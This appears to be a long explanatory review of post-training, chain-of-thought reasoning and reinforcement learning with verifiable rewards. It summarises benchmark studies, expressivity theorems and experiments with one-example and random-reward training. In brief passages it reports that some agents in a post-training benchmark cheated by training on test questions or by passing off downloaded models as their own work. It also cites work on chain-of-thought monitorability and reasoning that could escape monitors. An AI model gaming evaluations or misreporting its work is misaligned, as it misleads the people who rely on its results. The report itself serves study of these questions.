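RLHF without the pretraining term lowered scores on several standard benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and translation from French. Adding the pretraining term made the drops smaller and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues call such drops an "alignment tax".

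### GPT-4 on exams and as an agent

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the LSAT law-school test to sommelier theory. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. Chemistry, for example, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of only four answers on a 30-question exam. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

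OpenAI's test setup favoured the base model. Each prompt contained several solved questions with written explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The prompt thus showed the model what format to use and led it to reason first, which post-training would otherwise have to teach. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method for those probably favoured a model that follows instructions. RLHF did greatly improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It also made the model's confidence less reliable, whereas the base model's stated probabilities had closely matched how often it was right.

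METR's March 2024 study, which produced the GPT-4 agent scores Aschenbrenner cited, gives a very different picture of the same base model. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups. Some were practical, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service or stopping a program from being shut down, but questions and reasoning puzzles carried about three-fifths of the weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its score had levelled off.

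METR first compared models in the same scaffold, a simple loop that let the model run commands and Python code. For the base model, METR added a demonstration of how an agent behaves. GPT-4-base succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, and the GPT-4 version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30±6%. (The 20% that Aschenbrenner quoted is for the first release, in March 2023.) The gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model.

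METR then kept the June model but rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. This agent reached 38±6%, but the 8-point gain from these changes was not statistically significant. METR took the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Later comparisons of scaffolds have found larger differences.

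METR listed reasons its numbers could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two prompting the base model, so 5% may well be too low and the gain from post-training too high. It also kept some groups of tasks only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one of them, which probably exaggerates differences between agents of about that strength. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many known techniques untried.

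If post-training mainly makes a model more reliable, that would explain both the exam and agent results. An exam question needs one short answer in a format the prompt has already shown, while an agent has to choose a sensible action, in the right format, many times in a row. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the agent completes the task 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore produce a jump like the one METR measured without adding any new skill. METR's data don't test this explanation, though, and OpenAI may also have taught the model something about acting as an agent.

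### Does the training only teach a style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Meta and several universities, made the strongest case that training after pretraining teaches a model little. Their paper, *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that this later training mostly selects a format. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

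On 300 test prompts, raters judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with RLHF, in 65% of cases. Adding only 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. However, Zhou and colleagues said their model was less robust than commercial ones.

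Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared post-trained and base models token by token. They had a post-trained model answer a question, then gave the base model the question and the answer so far to check which token it would have written next. On average, 77.7% of the post-trained model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of a refusal, while the factual words were mostly the same.

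Lin and colleagues then skipped training and wrote a prompt with a short description of a good assistant and three example answers. With this prompt, two of the three base models they tested scored higher than their official post-trained versions on a 1–5 scale, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. They still thought that training might be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Counting tokens understates what training does, because at every position the base model continues an answer that the post-trained model began. An early token can determine the rest of the answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama 2's base model starts with a heading,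 adds the three prices and gets $203. The post-trained version starts with "To find the total cost", works out the cost of each item and correctly gets $694.

Chen and colleagues tested how much of this improvement was style. They trained only the base model's final layer, which converts its internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the post-trained model. In the bakery problem, this restyled model calculated the cost of all three items correctly but gave the wrong total, $894. Across two sizes of Llama 2, changing the final layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% of the improvement on GSM8K. Style therefore accounts for much of the improvement, partly because setting out a problem in steps is a style that also helps a model solve it.

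The strong form of the hypothesis also implies that a few general examples should be enough for any task. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this with Llama 3 8B. The model scored 14.7% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics problems. But when GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the more accurate version's 0.24%. This badly weakens any argument for the hypothesis that rests on preferences alone, including the LIMA experiment. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

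Prompting also does worse on harder tests of conversation. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried Lin and colleagues' prompt on more base models, including GPT-4-base, using MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4-base scored 7.96 out of 10 on the first question, against 8.96 for the released GPT-4, but only 5.04 against 9.03 on the follow-up. The prompt contained no follow-up questions, and adding some helped the two smaller models on which Zhao and colleagues tried this.

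| Model and test | Cheap method | Score with cheap method | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, answer quality out of 5 (Lin and colleagues) | Three examples in the prompt | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, answer quality out of 5 (Lin and colleagues) | Three examples in the prompt | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 3 70B, MT-Bench out of 10 (Zhao and colleagues) | Three examples in the prompt | 6.40 | 8.74 |
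| GPT-4, MT-Bench out of 10 (Zhao and colleagues) | Three examples in the prompt | 6.50 | 8.99 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K (Chen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples | 11.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K (Chen and colleagues) | New final layer only | 22.6% | 32.4% |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend the hypothesis against Raghavendra and colleagues by replying that a model may need many examples to reach its *best* score and still have most of the ability from the start. They measure how short a program can be and still bring a model to a given score. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and far larger programs hardly improved on that. They also object that Chen and colleagues' method is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failures don't show that the ability was missing.

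This is a fair defence of the weaker claim that a base model is often close to a good score, but not of the claim that later training teaches only format. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found different effects for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which fits most of this evidence. In a model with a billion parameters, a small amount of fine-tuning taught the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then improved the reasoning.

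### How much of the gain can AI agents reproduce?

If post-training mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has, it should be fairly easy to repeat. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can post-train a model themselves. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours. According to Epoch AI, the agent chooses its own data and methods and gets no starter code or human help. The test uses four base models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, health advice and open-ended writing.

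In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Some of the agent's 23.2% must have come from what the base models could already do, so it reproduced less than half of the developers' gains. The agent also had an easier goal in one respect, because it could tune a model for one benchmark at a time, while a developer's release has to handle all of them. This narrow tuning sometimes beat the developers' versions. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89% on the function-calling test, higher than Google's own post-trained version.

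These results don't show that the remaining gain consists of new abilities. Ten hours on one processor is very little compute, and the agents may have chosen poor data or wasted time. Agents have also improved since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, runs the benchmark with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by organising the agent's work, for example by separating data preparation, training and evaluation into fixed steps.

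Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that its developer had already post-trained and submitting it as their own work. Anyone using the benchmark to judge how easily post-training can be repeated has to check for such cheating, because a downloaded model would appear to reproduce the developer's gains in full.

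## Why does writing out intermediate steps help, and when does it not?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its working before the answer, without changing its parameters. In 2022, this tripled some mathematics scores. Much of the gain seems to come from extra computation, because a language model can do only a limited amount for each token it writes. That would also explain why writing out steps does little for questions that only require recall.

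### The experiments of 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model's responses to the same word problem under two different prompts. The problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. Both prompts begin with a solved problem about Roger's tennis balls. When the solved problem included only its final answer, the model gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the solved problem included the working (Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

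Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight examples of this kind by hand and used the same eight on four sets of mathematics problems. They tested five families of models, the largest being PaLM with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above the 55% of a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a verifier. Scores on problems that took a single operation barely rose, and sometimes fell.

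Writing out steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains in which LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, had reached a wrong answer. In 46% of them the reasoning was almost right, with one slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. The rest contained serious misunderstandings.

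A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the single sentence "Let's think step by step." The model wrote its reasoning after this sentence, then gave its final answer in response to a second prompt. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT.

| Model and benchmark | Prompt | Direct answer | With written steps | Majority vote over many chains |
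|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | Eight examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | One sentence | 12.5% | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| PaLM 540B, MultiArith | One sentence | 25.5% | 66.1% | 89.0% |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | Eight examples | 15.6% | 48.7% | – |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | One sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% | – |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | One sentence | 17.7% | 78.7% | – |

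Eight solved examples that left out the working raised text-davinci-002's GSM8K score only from 10.4% to 15.6%, so most of the improvement came from the steps rather than the examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped PaLM, a base model, as much as it helped text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, so the effect doesn't depend on instruction training.

Some of the other gains that Kojima and colleagues reported are partly an effect of formatting. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. Writing out the steps raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but guessing on a yes-or-no question should give about 50%, so the direct answers probably often came in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. With a different prompt for the final answer, the direct score was 53.8% and the score with steps was 87.8%. The same change removed the gain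 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, but not the gain on MultiArith.

The table's last column shows a refinement called self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes many different chains for the same problem, and a program takes the most common final answer. This needs no further training, and it improved on a single chain in all four models tested.

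Voting works when correct chains agree and mistaken ones reach different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its chains and splits the rest evenly among six wrong answers. Out of 40 chains, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one about 4, so the vote is nearly always correct. But if the other 60% of the chains all give the same wrong answer, voting makes the model less accurate on that problem. Unlike pass@k, voting gives the user one answer, but it still requires generating all the chains.

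### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If a problem requires more sequential steps, each depending on the last, than the stack can perform, a model that must answer immediately can't complete them all. A longer question doesn't help, because the model processes the extra tokens in parallel through the same number of layers.

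Writing a token gets around this limit. The last layer produces the token, the model feeds it back into the first layer, and the next pass can build on a finished result. With $L$ layers and $N$ written tokens, up to about $N \times L$ layers can act in sequence. A model with 100 layers that writes 200 tokens can therefore apply up to about 20,000 layers in sequence instead of 100.

The text also serves as memory. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", it can look up the result instead of working it out again. But each token carries little information back to the model's first layer, about 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens, so the model has to spell out its intermediate results in words or digits.

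Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone explains the gains. They prompted models to write only dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation for the problem. The models scored about the same as when they answered directly, so Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation by itself was not the reason for the gains. This result doesn't rule out the explanation from serial computation, because the dots only let the model do more computation in parallel. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer for further processing.

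### What theorists have proved

Mathematical work on *expressivity*, meaning what a network could compute if its parameters were ideal, makes this argument precise. A good example is a shuffling task that *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses in its experiments. Five objects start in positions A to E, and the model gets a list of swaps. Suppose the objects are a book, a cup, a key, a pen and a ring:

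1. Swap A and B: cup, book, key, pen, ring.
2. Swap B and C: cup, key, book, pen, ring.
3. Swap A and E: ring, key, book, pen, cup.

The order of the swaps matters, since doing the second before the first would have put the key in A, so the model can't just count how often each swap occurs. Writing down the arrangement after every swap makes each update easy, because the model needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. If it has to give the final arrangement at once, it must combine all the swaps inside its layers.

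*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length if it stores its internal numbers with a fixed number of digits. If the number of digits may grow slowly with the input's length, the same conclusion depends on $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, a widely held but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. Roughly, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input gets, and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

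The problem uses five objects because, with four or fewer, it would break up into simpler parts that a fixed number of layers can handle, given enough precision. But *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough even for five objects if the model is allowed to write out its steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of steps. Their central result is

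$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)).$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps for an input of length $n$. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve by writing about $t(n)$ tokens before answering. So a transformer with ideal parameters can imitate any such Turing machine by writing roughly one token per step.

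| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | If $n$ = 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | 10 | Little more, if anything |
| About $n$ | 1,000 | Also everything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, including the swaps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

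Li and colleagues similarly prove that a transformer with $T$ written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which can be done in parallel, was easy without written steps. The other three tasks, including composing permutations (the general form of the swaps), needed a very deep network or were out of reach without steps, but a shallow network was enough with them. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) still places essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

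These theorems are about what a transformer could do with some set of parameters, which training may never find. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* points out that only a few of the written tokens determine success in the swap task, and that these can be hard to learn with standard training. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses a slightly modified network design and an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight equally over some tokens and ignores the rest.

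The negative half of the theory also implies little about any particular list, because it guarantees only that a model working in one pass must fail at some length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and about 20 for a million. A model with dozens of layers might therefore manage quite long lists in one pass, if it had learned how.

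### Extra computation or hidden knowledge?

Aschenbrenner counted chain of thought as an unhobbling, which people usually take to mean that the model had the ability all along. The expressivity results support a different reading at least as well. A model that can carry out one swap may be unable to carry out a thousand in a single pass. In that case, writing out the steps lets the model work out an answer it didn't already have.

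Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this. They gave the model examples in which the reasoning came after the answer, and it scored about the same as it did without any reasoning. These examples might have helped if written reasoning only brought relevant knowledge to the surface, but the model benefited only when it could use the steps to reach its answer.

More computation is not enough if the model doesn't already have the underlying ability. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, adding a single sentence with no information about the problem tripled or quadrupled scores, which they took as a sign of "untapped" abilities. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which even examples with incorrect reasoning improved results, so the examples can't have been teaching the model how to solve the problems. Small models gained nothing because they got individual steps wrong too often for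 a whole chain to come out right, even though one or two layers can be enough in theory.

The theorems also can't explain why a model outputs 27 apples. That problem takes two operations, and a large model has far more than two layers. The models of 2022 probably hadn't learned to chain the operations together internally. If so, better training should reduce the need for written steps on easy problems, as it has since.

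The model could already do each step, and one sentence was enough to make it use them, but the computation that joined the steps was new each time. So chain of thought doesn't fit well under either "drawn out" or "newly taught", and a description of what a model can do needs to include how much text it may write.

### Where the prompt adds little

If written steps help by adding serial computation, they should help most on problems with many dependent operations. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found roughly this pattern. It combined a survey of published comparisons with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out steps helped a lot on mathematics and logic, and much less on other kinds of task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, answering directly gave almost the same accuracy as reasoning first, unless the question or the response contained an equals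 sign.

That result makes sense for questions of fact, because a model that doesn't know which treaty ended a war can't find out by writing out steps. The same paper found that much of the gain from chain of thought came from carrying out symbolic operations, such as calculations, more accurately, and that a program built to solve such problems did this better than the model's written steps.

The pattern is partly due to prompting, since Ho and Berg found that the gains for reasoning models were not confined to mathematics. A prompt can draw only on the reasoning habits a model already has, while reasoning models have been trained to use long chains of reasoning.

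The same training makes the prompt largely redundant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes this training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". A model that already writes out its reasoning unasked has little to gain from the instruction to think step by step that helped models in 2022. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, passes on similar advice about longer instructions. He suggests that users archive some of their old instruction files, because the extra guidance could push newer models towards worse solutions. This is a practitioner's impression and not a controlled test.

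### Hard problems without written steps

Models have meanwhile become much better at answering immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" means chain of thought) compares two OpenAI models on 37 benchmarks with written reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them.

| Benchmark, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
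|---|---|---|
| GSM1K, problems in the style of GSM8K | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Looking up a chain of facts, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

In 2022, models with over 100 billion parameters solved less than a fifth of the problems in GSM8K when they answered directly. Current scores show that the transformer architecture did not make those problems impossible to solve in one pass. But the improvement is very uneven, and puzzles that require a long search remain hard.

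The post also tries to express the ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is much less certain, because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks and the collection contains few long tasks. A curve fitted to the real results gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would score zero on them, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks, and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which seems the safer conclusion.

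The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump using only mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, without writing out steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models the institute tested had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models take.

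Better pretraining accounts for at least part of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as the base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written steps. A correlation across released models doesn't by itself prove that pretraining is the cause, since newer models differ in other ways too.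 But it fits Pachocki's (2026) argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

OpenAI's study found that some changes to the network's architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. Raschka discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. Looping adds serial computation without adding text, so it would do part of what a chain of thought does. The limits that theorists have proved still apply if the number of loops is fixed, since the network is then effectively just deeper, but not if the model can loop for longer on harder problems.

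Astra even gains from text that contains no reasoning. The time-horizon post describes a test that added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of the question. With 500 of these filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, although it wrote no steps. On GPQA Diamond the gain was about 4 points, and on a test of numerical strategy a small number of filler tokens lowered the score. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so in mathematics the gain must come from the extra parallel computation that the tokens allow. The models that Wei and colleagues tested with dots in 2022 could not use this extra computation.

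The value of chain of thought therefore depends heavily on the model and the problem. Written steps added 30 points or more on grade-school mathematics in 2022, but could add at most 3 points to Astra's score on GSM1K. Newer models now benefit mainly on much harder problems.

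## How does reinforcement learning produce reasoning models, and how little of the model must change?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns a base model into a reasoning model. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, without needing demonstrations of how to reason. In some models, training on a single problem, starting each response with a fixed word, or giving random rewards can reproduce much of the gain, which suggests that the model needs to change only a little. But how well these shortcuts work depends heavily on what the model saw in pretraining, and on hard problems the simplest of them can fail to reproduce most of the gain.

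### How the training works

A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each step of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

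The comparison in step 3 is called the advantage. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, it is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

the reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one.

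If the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only about 1.6% of groups of 16, while one that solves it in 10% of attempts will do so in about 81%. RLVR therefore has to start from successes that the model already reaches by chance.

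GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

usually with a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The clipping removes any further benefit from raising a good answer's probability by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, or from cutting a bad answer's below a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. This technical detail turns out to matter for the experiments with random rewards.

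### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known public demonstration of RLVR is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published that January. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags, but gave no advice on how to reason.

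At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in all. It received one reward for correctness and another for using the tags. A program checked correctness by comparing final answers or running code against tests. RLHF uses a learned reward model, but DeepSeek did not use one here because models tend to exploit its errors in large-scale training.

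DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. During training, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Its answers grew steadily longer, up to thousands of tokens, and more often included checks and alternative approaches. At one point the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work.

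DeepSeek described these habits as emerging from the training, but the base model may already have shown them, though rarely. R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, R1, by fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning.

### A thousand examples, or one

If the base model already has most of what it needs, much less training should be enough. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) skipped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data. *LIMO* extends to reasoning the argument of *LIMA* that pretraining supplies the knowledge. It points out that Llama 3 was pretrained on 3.7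 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice as much as Llama 2's entire training data.

The small number of examples hides how much selection went into them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and kept only those that strong reasoning models, including R1, often failed to solve. In a similar experiment with 1,000 examples, picking them at random instead of for difficulty, diversity and quality lowered the score on AIME 2024 by about 30 points. A long, carefully chosen solution can teach a method as well as a format, so success with a small dataset is weaker evidence than it seems that the model already had the ability.

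RLVR on one problem avoids this difficulty, because the model sees no worked solution. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Training on one problem raised the model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

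Another problem that worked well for training was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it and had trouble only with the last step, the cube root of 2,048. It most often gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but the answer key had 12.8. Training therefore rewarded a slightly wrong answer, and the model still improved on other problems, though it is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from this one.

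The model made 1,024 attempts at its one training problem in each training step. It mastered that problem within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for well over 1,000 more. Eventually its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that better formatting explained much of the improvement from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the improvement from training on the full dataset. They also got a 27-point gain without rewarding correct answers, using only a term in the training objective that makes the model's outputs more varied. A base model's score of 36% on MATH-500 can therefore greatly understate its mathematical ability.

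It is less clear how widely one-example training works. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on a single mathematics problem could improve performance in several other subjects. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-example training worked only on kinds of task where the model was already strong. The method seems to depend on the model's latent ability and to do little to make up for a lack of it.

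### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) extended this idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with worse and worse rewards in place of the correct ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Which answers get the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
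| Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the normal gain. Shao and colleagues traced much of this gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and predicted its output without being able to run it. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code reasoning to over 90%.

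A test by Shao and colleagues supports this explanation. Without further training, they made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no such useful habit, fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Uninformative rewards also failed to help almost every model outside the Qwen family. Llama models and OLMo models, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse.

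Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random updates should cancel out on average. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%, so clipping limits only decreases in its probability. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits. Over many random updates, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, although some runs improved or got worse by chance.

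Others think the reason is that Qwen had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that uninformative rewards switch the model to retrieving memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on them. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, rewards other than correctness changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

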